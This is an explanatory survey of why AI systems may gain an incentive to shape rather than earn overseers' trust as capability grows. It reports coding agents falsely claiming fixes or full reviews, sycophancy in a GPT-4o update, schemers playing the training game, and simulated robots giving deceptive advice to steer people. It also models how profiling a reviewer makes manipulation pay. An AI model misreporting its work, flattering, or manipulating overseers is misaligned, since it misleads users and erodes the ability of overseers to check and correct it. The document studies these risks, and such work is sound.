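# Why an incentive to manage overseer trust may strengthen as AI capability grows

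## What it means for an AI system to earn or to shape an overseer's trust

Developers rely largely on people's opinions of an AI system's work to decide how to train it, whether to release it and how closely to supervise it. A system can get a favourable judgement by doing good work and letting people see it, or by influencing how they judge. Since about 2022, some AI safety researchers have argued that influencing people's judgement becomes more effective, relative to doing good work, as systems become more capable. But more capable systems can also do honest work more easily, and people build better tools for checking it.

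A case from a software project shows the difference between earning trust and shaping it. A developer asked a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself, to repair a program that kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before anything used them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after the developer complained. The code was discarding every database command it was supposed to run. The case appears in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) and comes from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents.

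The agent really did make the edit, but its claim about the edit was false. If the developer hadn't restarted the server, the false report would have received the same approval as a working fix. The agent need not have meant to mislead anyone.

Such reports are common, though the measured rate depends on how serious a false claim must be to count. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts only cases in SWE-chat that were flagrant or had serious consequences, and reports severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. A miscounted to-do list would count toward the first figure but not the second. In the constructed tests of *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in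 67.9% of runs, and for every model, most of these incomplete runs ended in a report that claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

### Overseers, trust and trustworthiness

An overseer is whoever judges an AI system and acts on that judgement. The overseer may be a paid rater, a user, a developer, or an automated grader standing in for one of them.

Research on how people use automated machinery usually treats trust as an attitude. John Lee and Katrina See, in a widely used 2004 review, define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Another tradition looks at what the trusting party does, such as no longer checking up on the party they trust.

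*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) models this behavioural idea using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy those who do well. Two players choose to cooperate or defect in each of many rounds. Checking what the partner did lowers a player's payoff by a small amount, ε. A trusting player checks every round until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber the defections by more than a threshold, θ. From then on the player cooperates and checks only occasionally, with probability p in each round. If a check reveals a defection, the player returns to checking every round and responding to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection. Trust in the population is the frequency of strategies that cut back on checking, so it can be measured without examining a person's thoughts or the inside of a neural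 network.

The model also includes a player that exploits this habit by cooperating until the threshold and then defecting in every round. By Perret and colleagues' formula, in a game of 50 rounds with a threshold of three, this player collects the defector's reward for about four rounds if its partner checks a quarter of the time, and for about 21 if its partner checks one round in 25. They compare this strategy to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. Trusting strategies still stayed common across a wide range of values for the payoff lost by checking, because a player who checks every round loses that amount each time. An overseer can therefore have good reason to trust even when someone may abuse that trust.

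The game assumes that a check always reveals the truth, but an AI system can influence some of the checks on it. Restarting the server was the kind of check the game assumes. Reading the agent's report was easier, but the agent wrote the report and could have made it misleading.

Trust here means the overseer's willingness to rely on a system with less checking. Decisions to grant approval, deployment, access or autonomy are imperfect signs of that willingness. Yang and colleagues cite a caution from Baltes and colleagues that accepting a piece of work is not enough to show trust in whoever produced it. A developer in a hurry, for example, may well merge code that they do not trust. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely how well it would serve the overseer if relied on.

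A system earns trust when it does work that deserves trust and lets the overseer see that work accurately. It shapes trust when it raises the overseer's opinion of it by influencing their judgement, without becoming correspondingly more trustworthy. Flattery shapes trust, and so does a summary that omits a failed test. A clear, well-organised report also influences the reader, but it earns trust because it helps them see the work accurately. The rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* offers a workable way to distinguish the two. The test is whether a user who read only the agent's prose would form a false picture when the agent had an accurate one available, regardless of the agent's intent.

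An AI system can shape an overseer's trust by doing good work. The exploiter in the game really does cooperate in the opening rounds, and its partner sees those rounds correctly but misjudges what will happen once the checking stops.

### Where trust enters a system's payoff

For an AI system, a payoff is anything that makes a behaviour more likely to persist or gives the system more freedom to act. The word does not imply that the system wants anything. Trust affects payoffs in at least four places.

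Overseers' opinions affect a system most directly through ratings used in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare a system's outputs, and training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. Users can also supply ratings. OpenAI disclosed that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, may together have caused this.

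People are too slow to score every output, so developers also use automated graders, which are either models that predict a rater's judgment or language models that act as judges. These graders can reward the appearance of success. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, a system trained to predict how software tools would respond to an agent, which learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. Its scores from the judge rose without any gain in accuracy. But persuasion alone often fails. In another experiment they cite, fixed persuasive replies unrelated to the task won fewer than 1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, while attacks built around the structure of the judging did far better.

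Approval also affects decisions about release and retraining. According to OpenAI's account, the company tests a promising model on a small number of users before launch and looks at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. So user approval counted both in training the April update and in deciding to release it. After release, developers retrain a model when they notice something wrong with it and leave it as it is if it seems fine.

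Finally, users decide how much to let a system do. Developers increasingly hand a task to an agent, then use its report to decide what to review. If an agent's reports read well, developers may review its work less closely and perhaps let it run commands without asking each time. The reader of the report may also be another AI agent that is taking over the work and has no other account of what happened.

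### Three routes from incentive to behaviour

An incentive is a difference in payoff between two behaviours. It exists whether or not a system responds to it, and a system might come to respond in three quite different ways.

Selection is the simplest way a system can come to shape an overseer's trust. Training reinforces whatever behavior scores well, even if the system has no concept of trust, raters or scores. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an early case where researchers used human ratings to train a system to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, and the raters approved because it looked like a grasp. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* calls bundles of such habits "kludges". The habits can include flattering the user or writing code that contains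 the expected test answers.

A system might instead learn to pursue approval for its own sake. Ngo and colleagues suggest that if raters regularly reward answers because of false beliefs, the system may acquire the goal of being as convincing as possible. It would then look for new ways to convince raters, including ones that training never reinforced.

In the remaining route, which is strategic, the system wants to be trusted because trust will help it reach some further goal. Ngo and colleagues argue that high reward would serve such a system by making its supervisors more likely to deploy it and training less likely to alter its goals. A system of this kind is usually called a schemer. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes schemers from systems that care only about reward within the current episode, the stretch of activity over which training adds up the score. It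 also allows for a system that understands its situation and has long-range goals but does not pursue high reward in training, because doing so would not serve those goals.

All three kinds of system may behave identically in training, since the same behaviour scores best for each, but their behaviour diverges later. A bundle of habits is unlikely to produce a competent plan in an unfamiliar situation, whereas a schemer may drop its good behaviour as soon as it stops being useful. Because these differences may not show in training, present-day evidence is hard to interpret. *Why do models task game* examines whether models that make unfinished tasks look finished have a real propensity to do so, follow a crude rule of thumb or misunderstand the user.

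The argument that capability strengthens the incentive to shape trust needs only one of these routes. Someone who finds scheming machines far-fetched can object to the strategic route, but that objection doesn't apply to cases like the claw. The route matters for how bad things could get, and *Scheming AIs* treats schemers as considerably more frightening than systems that seek reward within an episode. It also matters for prediction. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training favours explicit reasoning about reward over habits that merely score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), working at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking.

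### Where the argument came from

The argument took much of its present form in 2022, when Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures*, imagined a company called Magma training a single powerful model called Alex. Magma trains Alex with human feedback on a wide variety of tasks, tries to make it as capable as possible, and takes only obvious safety measures. Cotra made these assumptions to see what would follow from them, not as a forecast.

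According to Cotra, Alex therefore learns to "play the training game". It makes its behaviour look as good as possible to the people who score it and disregards their intentions wherever those conflict with a high score. Alex is like a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking. Cotra's list of what brings reward in the laboratory includes real performance on tasks, telling people what they want to hear, and cultivating an image of trustworthiness.

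If training contains even a few situations in which a misleading answer scores higher than an honest one, and Alex can recognise them, then watching for such situations scores better than always being honest. If training contains none, the two strategies tie, so honesty never has the advantage. Better-informed raters would help, but in the *Appendices* to the report Cotra argues that Alex would then tailor its answers to the best raters Magma could plausibly afford. Requiring Alex to justify its answers would work well in mathematics, where proofs are easy to check, but much less well in economics or policy.

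Cotra's critics replied that honesty might be an especially simple or natural strategy, which training would settle on even if another strategy scored higher. Cotra thought it unwise to assume that a training method powerful enough to produce Alex would fall short in exactly the way that suits its makers. That is a reason for caution but not a proof, since nobody had a system like Alex to test. Cotra conceded in 2022 that existing models lacked the creativity and self-knowledge to play the training game. That concession is now partly out of date, as the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

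Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's paper, first released later in 2022, adopted Cotra's term "situational awareness" for a system's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances. It tied the argument more closely to published experiments. It also identified a difficulty with using penalties to fix the problem. When supervisors punish the misbehaviour they catch, the system may learn to behave better or may learn which misbehaviour goes unnoticed, and these can look the same from the outside.

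### The argument in five steps

Stripped of its scenarios, the argument runs as follows.

1. What a system gains, whether a higher score, a release or more freedom, depends partly on what its overseer believes about its work.
2. The overseer cannot check everything, so a system can sometimes improve those beliefs without improving the work.
3. Growing capability makes such influence more effective or harder to catch. A stronger system can predict its overseer better, recognise tests more often and take on work that is longer and harder to check.
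4. Growing capability also makes honest work cheaper, and overseers improve their checks and penalties. Where these gains are smaller than the gains to influence, the balance of payoffs shifts towards shaping trust.
5. Training, or the system's own planning, responds to payoffs, so systems shape trust more.

The first two steps are almost purely descriptive. Much of the dispute is about step 4, which compares how quickly earning trust and shaping it become easier. Evidence that shaping gets easier is not enough to settle that step, because earning may be getting easier faster.

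Steps 1 to 4 lead to the conclusion that the incentive grows, and step 5 adds the claim that systems act on it more. Cotra made the same distinction in a footnote, where "incentivized" means only that Alex would get more reward for playing the training game than for behaving otherwise. She treated whether training would find that behaviour as a separate question, though she believed it would.

The incentive to mislead and the frequency of misleading reports can each change without the other. If a stronger version of the database agent could write a report so convincing that no developer bothered to restart the server, the incentive to mislead would be greater. But the agent's behaviour may not change if it never produced such a report in training and does not reason about what reviewers will accept. If the developer instead keeps the old agent and the old, fallible grader but trains for twice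 as long, misleading reports may become much more common, even though the difference in score between an honest and a misleading report is the same as before. A rise or fall in misleading reports from one generation of models to the next therefore does not by itself show that the incentive has changed.

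## A simple model of when shaping trust pays better than earning it

A small model can make the comparison in step 4 of the argument precise. Suppose a coding agent has a limited amount of effort, B, for a task, such as the computing time it can use before it must hand in the work. It divides B between real work on the repair, e, and shaping trust by making the repair look good, m, so that e + m = B.

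The model looks for the division that brings the most trust, whether training or the system's own planning leads to it.

### Diminishing returns on both sides

Start with the assumption that each kind of effort brings less and less as the system does more of it. A square root has this property, since four times the effort gives only twice the result. Trust is then

trust = v√e + k√m

Here √e is the quality of the work, v is the visibility of real work (how much trust each unit of quality brings), and k is the return to shaping trust.

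The system gains the most trust when the last unit of effort adds the same amount whether it goes to work or to shaping. Otherwise, the system could gain more by moving effort to whichever adds more. The last unit of work adds v/(2√e), and the last unit of shaping adds k/(2√m). Setting these equal gives m/e = k²/v², so shaping takes a fraction k²/(v² + k²) of the budget.

When the overseer judges quality well and is hard to influence, say v = 4 and k = 1, the share is 1/17, or about 6%. When v and k are both 2, it is 50%. When the overseer can barely judge quality but is easy to impress, say v = 1 and k = 2, it is 80%. Because v and k are squared, modest changes in either can shift the share considerably. For example, doubling k from 1 to 2 while v stays at 4 raises the share from 6% to 20%.

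The budget has dropped out of the formula, so a system with 1,000 units of effort divides them in the same proportions as a system with 10. The extra trust gained by shaping does grow with the budget. With v = 4 and k = 1, the best division brings 0.4 units more trust than honest work alone at a budget of 10, and 1.2 units more at a budget of 100. But trust from honest work grows in the same proportion, so the advantage stays at 3%. If greater capability only meant being able to do more of everything, it would not make shaping more attractive relative to honest work.

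A more general model leads to a similar result. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, studied people who can raise their score by improving or by gaming the evaluation, and worked out when an evaluator can design a rule that leads them to improve. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, extended the model to AI systems that receive a reward function and a compute budget. They proved that a larger budget lets a designer get larger amounts of the same mixes of outputs, but no new mixes.

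### Shaping that keeps paying

Now change one assumption and let every unit of shaping bring as much trust as the one before:

trust = v√e + km

This might describe a task that the system can more or less finish. Once the code works and reads clearly, more effort barely improves it, but the system can keep adding reassurances, and in this version of the model each one is as effective as the last.

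Each unit of shaping now brings the same return, k, while the return to work falls as the system does more of it. The system should therefore increase its work, e, until it reaches (v/2k)², and put the rest of its budget into shaping. With v = 4 and k = 0.5, work stops growing at 16 units. A system with a budget of 10 puts all of it into work. With a budget of 25, it puts 9 units, or 36%, into shaping, and with a budget of 100, it puts in 84%.

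In this version, a larger budget turns an honest system into one that mostly shapes trust, even though the overseer and the system's aims stay the same. When the budget grows from 16 to 100, the quality of the work stays at 4 units while trust rises from 16 to 58. An overseer who judged the system by their own confidence in it would believe it had become more than three times as good.

The result depends entirely on which activity has constant returns. If work has them instead, so that trust is ve + k√m, the system does a fixed amount of shaping and puts all further effort into work. With v = 0.5 and k = 4, the fixed amount is 16 units, which is 64% of a budget of 25 but only 16% of a budget of 100. The same case appears in an economic model of AI agents by Pinter (2026), a researcher at the Bank for International Settlements. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter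 finds that when useful work has constant returns, and prices and risks stay the same, the agent aims to divert a fixed amount of computing capacity from that work, however much capacity the agent has.

More generally, a growing budget shifts effort towards the activity whose returns diminish more slowly. So anyone who argues that greater capability leads systems to put more effort into shaping trust needs a reason to think that the returns to useful work diminish faster than the returns to persuasion. One possible reason is that a single task can be finished, after which only its appearance can improve. But the system can usually start another task, and persuasion can't gain any more trust from an overseer who has already stopped checking.

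The model also assumes that work and shaping compete for one budget. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) includes a model without that competition, in which usefulness and deception add separately to an AI's success in producing successors, so selection drives both to their maximum. That model may be more accurate for shaping that takes little effort. For example, a flattering sentence takes almost no effort away from a repair, so a system would include it whenever the expected gain exceeded the expected penalty.

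### Two reversals

Greater capability usually makes a system better at its work as well as giving it more effort to spend. Suppose each unit of effort now accomplishes four times as much, so that quality is √(4e). With v = 4 and k = 0.5 as before, the system puts its first 64 units of effort into work, instead of its first 16, and spends the rest on shaping trust. A system with a budget of 25 no longer spends anything on shaping, and one with a budget of 100 spends 36% on it instead of 84%.

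The original system also spent 36% of its budget on shaping when that budget was 25. The share is unchanged because the budget and the productivity of work have both grown fourfold. With v and k fixed, the share rises only if the budget grows faster than the productivity of honest work. The overseer has still gained a lot, because quality is now 16 units instead of 4. But doubling k, the return to shaping, cancels the effect of a fourfold productivity gain on the limit on work, which falls back to 16.

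The risk of being caught can also reverse the result. Suppose each unit of shaping has a 2% chance of being discovered, and each discovery reduces trust by 30 units. Each unit of shaping then gains 0.5 units of trust but has an expected loss of 0.6, so shaping lowers trust on average at any budget.

| Share of the budget that goes to shaping | B = 10 | B = 25 | B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to both (v = 4, k = 1) | 6% | 6% | 6% |
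| Constant returns to work only (v = 0.5, k = 4) | 100% | 64% | 16% |
| Constant returns to shaping only (v = 4, k = 0.5) | 0% | 36% | 84% |
| The same, with work four times as productive | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| The same as the third row, with a 2% chance per unit of losing 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are sensitive to the chance of discovery. If a system learned to halve that chance to 1%, the expected loss would fall to 0.3 and shaping would bring a net gain of 0.2 per unit. Shaping would then be worthwhile at any budget above 100.

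The deterrent also relies on the overseer being able to impose the loss repeatedly, because a one-time penalty of fixed size stops deterring once the gains from shaping are large enough. Suppose the overseer can take away 30 units only once. A system with a budget of 200 that spent 16 units on work and the rest on shaping would have a 98% chance of being caught at least once, but it could still expect to end up with about 79 units of trust, against 57 for a system that only worked.

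### The economics of agents with several tasks

Economists studied this kind of problem long before language models existed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and pay for it. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

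In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model, a worker (the agent) divides attention among several tasks for an employer (the principal). The burden on the worker depends only on total attention, so more attention to one task makes additional attention to the others more burdensome. The employer sees imperfect measures of some tasks and can pay a wage that rises with them. This makes the worker try harder, but it also steers attention towards whatever the employer measures. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be.

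In an extreme case, it is best to offer no bonus. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The job is worthless to the owner if the builder completely ignores the unmeasured qualities, and the builder will happily do a certain amount of work without a bonus. On a fixed wage, the builder doesn't mind how that work is divided and will follow the owner's wishes. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to focus entirely on the schedule, and the owner gets nothing of value. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the fixed wage is best here even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

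The conclusion changes when the tasks help each other. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach thinking, a school should reward test scores more strongly than it otherwise would. The same may hold for some of what an overseer can ask of an AI system. A coding agent that must write tests to show that its fix works may find bugs while writing them.

Most of this theory concerns neglect, such as when a teacher does teach basic skills but leaves other things untaught. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention people who tamper with the measure, including a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test. They note that one can rewrite the model with manipulation in place of measurement error and get the same optimal incentives.

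The fixed wage is hard to transfer to AI training, because a system that received the same score for every output would learn nothing from the scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy transfers more easily. An employer who can't measure a task well can restrict what else the worker is able to do, much as a developer can stop a coding agent from editing the tests used to evaluate its work.

The effect of a new capability depends heavily on which activity it makes easier. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models people who compete on the measured performance of their work, as job applicants do in a coding test. Each divides effort between creative work, which yields more for abler people, and routine work, which raises the score regardless of ability. In the model, people shift towards creative work as their own ability grows, and towards routine work as AI tools make it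 more productive. If the tools become good enough, people stop doing creative work altogether and the score no longer indicates their ability.

Qiu and colleagues tested the model by using a language model to count creative and routine techniques in nearly 1,500 programs from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. More skilled contestants used more creative techniques than others but about as many routine ones. The competitions predate ChatGPT, so the data support the prediction about ability but can't be used to test whether AI tools crowd out creative work.

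### Wang and Huang's proof of distortion

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply multitask theory directly to AI systems. Four of their five axioms are that the quality of work has N aspects, that any evaluation captures only K < N of them, that the agent's effort responds to the evaluation, and that the agent's budget B is finite. The fifth, about how aspects multiply when an agent has more tools, is needed only for a separate result on tool-using agents.

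Each aspect is worth w to the developer, and the evaluation rewards a measured aspect at a rate r. The agent behaves as if a measured aspect were worth λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang call λ the alignment gap. It lies between 0 and 1 and is the weight the agent puts on the evaluation's rewards rather than on what the developer wants.

Dividing the agent's weight on an aspect by the developer's gives what Wang and Huang call the distortion index, D:

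- for a measured aspect, D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ)
- for an unmeasured aspect, D = 1 − λ

Suppose a coding agent's developer cares equally about whether the code passes its tests and whether other people can maintain it, but the evaluation measures only the tests. If w is 1 for both aspects, r is 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the index is 0.9 for passing tests and 0.5 for maintainability. If both aspects have square-root returns, the agent puts 76% of its effort into passing tests, where the developer would have chosen 50%.

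Proposition 1 generalises the example. The agent never gives an unmeasured aspect more effort than the developer would, and usually gives it less, so the developer gets less value than the same budget could have produced. The proof uses the fact that unmeasured aspects have the lowest index. If the agent gave one of them more than the ideal amount, it would have to exceed the ideal amount on every other aspect too, because each gives the agent at least as strong an incentive relative to its worth. That would take more effort than the budget contains.

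Wang and Huang propose that developers calculate the index before release, since they can examine a reward model (the model that scores outputs in training) in a way that no employer can examine a manager's judgement. If raters struggle to tell a pleasing error from an unwelcome truth, the index for user satisfaction will be high, and the theory predicts sycophancy. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) builds a version of the index into software for inspecting reward models, but a high score there marks an aspect that the tests cover poorly.

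Wang and Huang mistakenly state that if all aspects have the same returns to effort, a measured aspect with an index below 1 gets too little effort. In the coding example, passing tests has an index of 0.9 but gets too much effort, 76% instead of 50%. Because the budget is fixed, only the indices' relative sizes can matter. The index ranks the aspects correctly when the developer values them equally, as in this example, but comparing it with 1 doesn't reliably show whether an aspect gets too much or too little effort.

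Proposition 1 shows that some distortion will occur, but not how large it will be or that it grows with capability. In the coding example, which has square-root returns, 76% of the agent's effort goes to passing tests and the developer loses about 4% of the attainable quality, whatever the budget. With logarithmic returns, where quality is log(1 + e), the share of effort that goes to passing tests falls from 93% at a budget of 1 to 65% at a budget of 100, so the more capable agent's effort is less distorted. Both cases satisfy the conditions of the proof.

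### The conjectured threshold and the capability trap

Proposition 1 describes an agent that takes the evaluation as given. Wang and Huang then consider an agent that can make itself harder to evaluate, for instance by producing work that the evaluator cannot follow. This is much closer to shaping trust, but for this case they offer two conjectures rather than theorems.

The model's first result is a critical level of capability, B*. The agent puts its whole budget into production until it passes B*, then spends part of it on degrading the evaluation. The paper connects this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops when it is strong. In the model, the agent's goals stay the same throughout, and only the relative returns change.

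The other conjecture is that the developer may be worse off just above B* than just below it. Wang and Huang use "capability trap" for such a range, where a more capable agent leaves the developer worse off.

Wang and Huang's partial argument for the threshold compares marginal returns. At a low budget, the first units of production are worth more than manipulation. At a high budget, the returns to production have diminished, while the benefit of manipulation has grown in proportion to B raised to a power β. The two marginal returns must therefore cross somewhere in between. Wang and Huang acknowledge that they have not shown in general that the net benefit of manipulation keeps rising with capability, and they describe their assumption about weakening evaluation as plausible but deniable.

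A more serious difficulty is that the argument assumes a growing payoff to manipulation, which is much of what it was supposed to show. The agent's objective, as Wang and Huang write it, adds a reward for every aspect that the evaluation measures, so an agent that hid an aspect from the evaluator would lose that reward and gain nothing in return. Any benefit from manipulation therefore has to be assumed separately, and the benefit they assume already depends on capability.

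The trust model shows how much the trap depends on that assumption. With constant returns to shaping and k fixed at 0.5, there is a threshold at a budget of 16 but no trap, because real work levels off rather than declining. If k instead grows with the budget, so that k = 0.005B, the system works honestly up to a budget of about 54. At a budget of 100 it does only 16 units of real work, and at 200 only 4. The trap appears once capability raises the return to shaping fast enough, with no other change to the model.

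Wang and Huang also leave out the two reversals. In their theory, capability is the size of the agent's effort budget, so a more capable agent has more effort to allocate but is no better at turning it into quality. Manipulation hurts the agent only by reducing its production, with no penalty if someone notices. And they assume that the evaluation's coverage doesn't grow as the agent improves, which rules out overseers who use better AI to check AI.

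Pinter's model suggests that the threshold conjecture is the more robust of the two. In the model, a firm's AI agent divides its computing capacity between useful work, which raises the firm's profit, and a task that raises only a proxy score, such as passing an evaluation without solving the intended problem. The first unit of capacity spent on the proxy has a sizeable but finite return. An agent with little capacity gets a higher return from useful work, so it diverts nothing. As its capacity grows, the return to further useful work falls, and at some point the agent does better by diverting some capacity to the proxy. So a threshold can exist even if the return from manipulation doesn't grow with capability. Making useful work more productive raises the threshold, as it does in the trust model.

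Beyond that point, as long as the wider risks in the economy stay the same, Pinter's agent splits additional capacity between diversion and useful work, and output continues to rise. Output can fall only if diversion by many firms' agents raises the risk of a loss that hits them all. Such a loss would reduce profits but not proxy scores, so a higher risk of it makes diversion still more attractive.

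Pinter also gives an example in which AI takes over some tasks from people while the amount of AI capacity stays fixed. Useful AI work becomes more valuable, and diversion falls from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%. If firms responded by installing more AI, the extra capacity could cancel that improvement.

### What would have to be measured

None of these models can predict how much shaping will occur, because nobody has good estimates of the quantities in them. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, and their central answers imply diverting between 1% and 7% of capacity. These are guesses, and Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory.

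For the trust model with constant returns to shaping, the quantities fit into one expression. Let a be the productivity of honest work, p the chance of discovery per unit of shaping, and L the trust lost at each discovery. Shaping begins to pay when the budget exceeds

a × (v / 2(k − pL))²

and never pays if pL is at least as large as k. Doubling the productivity of honest work doubles this threshold. Doubling the visibility of that work quadruples it, so helping overseers see quality deters shaping more than an equal proportional gain in the system's skill.

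Greater capability could change every term in the model. If the system gets better at predicting the overseer, k rises, unless the overseer expects to be influenced and discounts what they see. If it can tell when someone is checking, p falls, and if people cannot follow its work, v falls. The loss L depends on how much the system stands to gain from continued trust, which depends on how long the relationship lasts and how much the overseer has delegated. Only a, the productivity of honest work, should rise with capability almost by definition.

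## Better models of the overseer

Suppose two developers review the same coding agent's work. One reads the summary at the top of each report and looks for the number of passing tests. The other skips the report, restarts the server and reads the error log. A reassuring summary raises the first developer's trust but not the second's. So k, the return to shaping trust, depends on the overseer, and an agent that can tell the two developers apart gets a higher return from the same effort.

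The gain can be large. Suppose the agent has five ways to make flawed work look good: a confident tone, praise for the developer's design, a long list of trivial tests, technical vocabulary, and silence about a known fault. A developer responds to only one of them, which brings one unit of trust per unit of effort. If the agent doesn't know which one works and splits its effort equally among all five, k is 0.2; if it does know, k is 1. In the earlier model with constant returns to shaping and v = 4, the uninformed agent benefits from shaping only if its budget exceeds 100, while the informed agent benefits above 4. With a budget of 25, learning which one works would raise the share the agent spends on shaping from zero to 84%.

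The agent can also gain by knowing which errors a reviewer forgives, since it then needs to hide only the others. If it serves many people, it benefits from knowing who is easily persuaded, because flattery that works on them may annoy everyone else. Once someone has found a fault, the agent benefits from knowing whether that person will accept an apology alone or wants to see the repair. An apology can earn trust back when the agent also makes a real repair, but apologizing instead of repairing the fault shapes trust without earning it.

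An honest agent can use this knowledge too. If it knows that a developer reads error logs, it can put the relevant lines at the top of its report, which makes good work more visible and raises v. If it knows that the developer cares more about maintainable code than about speed, it wastes less effort on work the developer doesn't want, so its honest work becomes more productive. If it knows that the developer usually skips warnings, it can repeat an important one, though a dishonest agent could use the same knowledge to hide a fault among the warnings.

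### Robots that plan around human trust

Some roboticists give their robots an explicit mathematical model of human trust. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a person and a robot searching 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot enters each site first, scans it, and recommends whether the person should wear protective gear. Wearing the gear takes time, but going without it harms the person's health if there is a threat. With the simulation's weights, the wrong choice loses the team 49 points if a threat is present and 44 if there is none.

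The robot predicts trust from its own record. It keeps a total α for good experiences and a total β for bad ones, and expected trust is

α / (α + β)

A correct recommendation adds 10 to α. A wrong one adds 20 to β, because people's trust in machines responds more to failures than to successes. The person follows the robot's recommendation with a probability equal to expected trust.

If α is 100 and β is 50, trust is 0.67. One mistake lowers it to 0.59, and the robot then needs four correct recommendations to restore it. If trust is based on ten times as much experience, with α at 1,000 and β at 500, the same mistake lowers it by less than 0.01. A robot with this model can therefore calculate when a mistake would greatly reduce trust and when its record is long enough to keep the loss small.

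Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what people do when they don't follow the robot's recommendation. In the "disuse" model, they ignore the robot and rely on the intelligence reports the team had before the mission. In the "reverse psychology" model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends. Under each assumption, the robot chose the recommendations with the best expected result over the remaining sites.

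When the robot assumed reverse psychology and trust was low, its best plan was to give bad advice. The person would probably do the opposite, which was the right thing, and then discover that the robot had been wrong. That would lower trust further and make the person's next reaction even easier to predict. When trust was near the midpoint, the robot chose to lower it, since failures change trust faster than successes do. In the runs with the more accurate robot, teams that started with trust of 0.33 scored −768 on average, better than the −798 for teams that started at 0.67. By the end of the mission, the robot had driven trust in the low-trust teams down to 0.22.

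This robot lowered trust, whereas shaping trust means raising it, but both depend on reliably predicting how a person will react. Someone who always does the opposite of what they are told is as easy to steer as someone who always obeys. The manipulation disappeared under the disuse model, because a distrustful person could fall back on their own judgement and the robot gained nothing by giving bad advice.

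In the simulations with low starting trust, the team also scored about 100 points higher when the robot had an accurate model of the person. With a person who used reverse psychology, the team scored −768 if the robot assumed this and −878 if it assumed disuse. With a person who ignored the robot, the scores were −711 for the correct assumption and −809 for the wrong one. The robot gained the extra points through deception in the first case and through honest advice in the second. When trust started low and the robot had the wrong model of the person, detecting threats more accurately did not improve the team's score.

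### What a reward for trust pays for

To stop the manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for gaining trust to the robot's reward. The bonus was worth about 30 points at the first site and only 0.04 at the last, so the robot had the most reason to build trust early. With the bonus, the robot gave honest advice in most situations. When starting trust was low and the human was the reverse-psychology type, final trust rose from 0.22 to 0.35, while the team's score fell from −768 to −833. The robot still manipulated the human at the last site, where the bonus was negligible and trust had no further use.

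The general formula gives a bonus to any action that raises trust. In the simulation, the robot received the bonus whenever its recommendation matched what was at the site, so it was rewarded for being right. The difference doesn't matter there, because being right is the only way to raise trust and the person always finds out the truth. But if a system can also raise trust with flattery or with a report that nobody checks, a bonus for trust would reward shaping.

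*ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulates a version of the card game Cheat, in which an opponent lays cards face down and says what they are. A player decides whether to accuse the opponent of cheating, with advice from a robot teammate. The robot knows whether the opponent cheated, but the player doesn't know that the robot knows. If the player accuses the opponent, the cards are turned over, and the player's trust in the robot then rises or falls. If not, the cards stay hidden and trust doesn't change.

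Yu and colleagues trained the robot on thousands of recorded games. When they rewarded it only for the team's success, it learned reverse psychology, advising distrustful players to do the opposite of what it wanted. This worked 3,484 times when the opponent was cheating. In those cases the robot advised against an accusation, the player made one anyway, and the cards showed that the advice had been bad. It worked only 454 times when the opponent was honest. In those cases the robot urged an accusation, the player declined, and nobody saw the cards.

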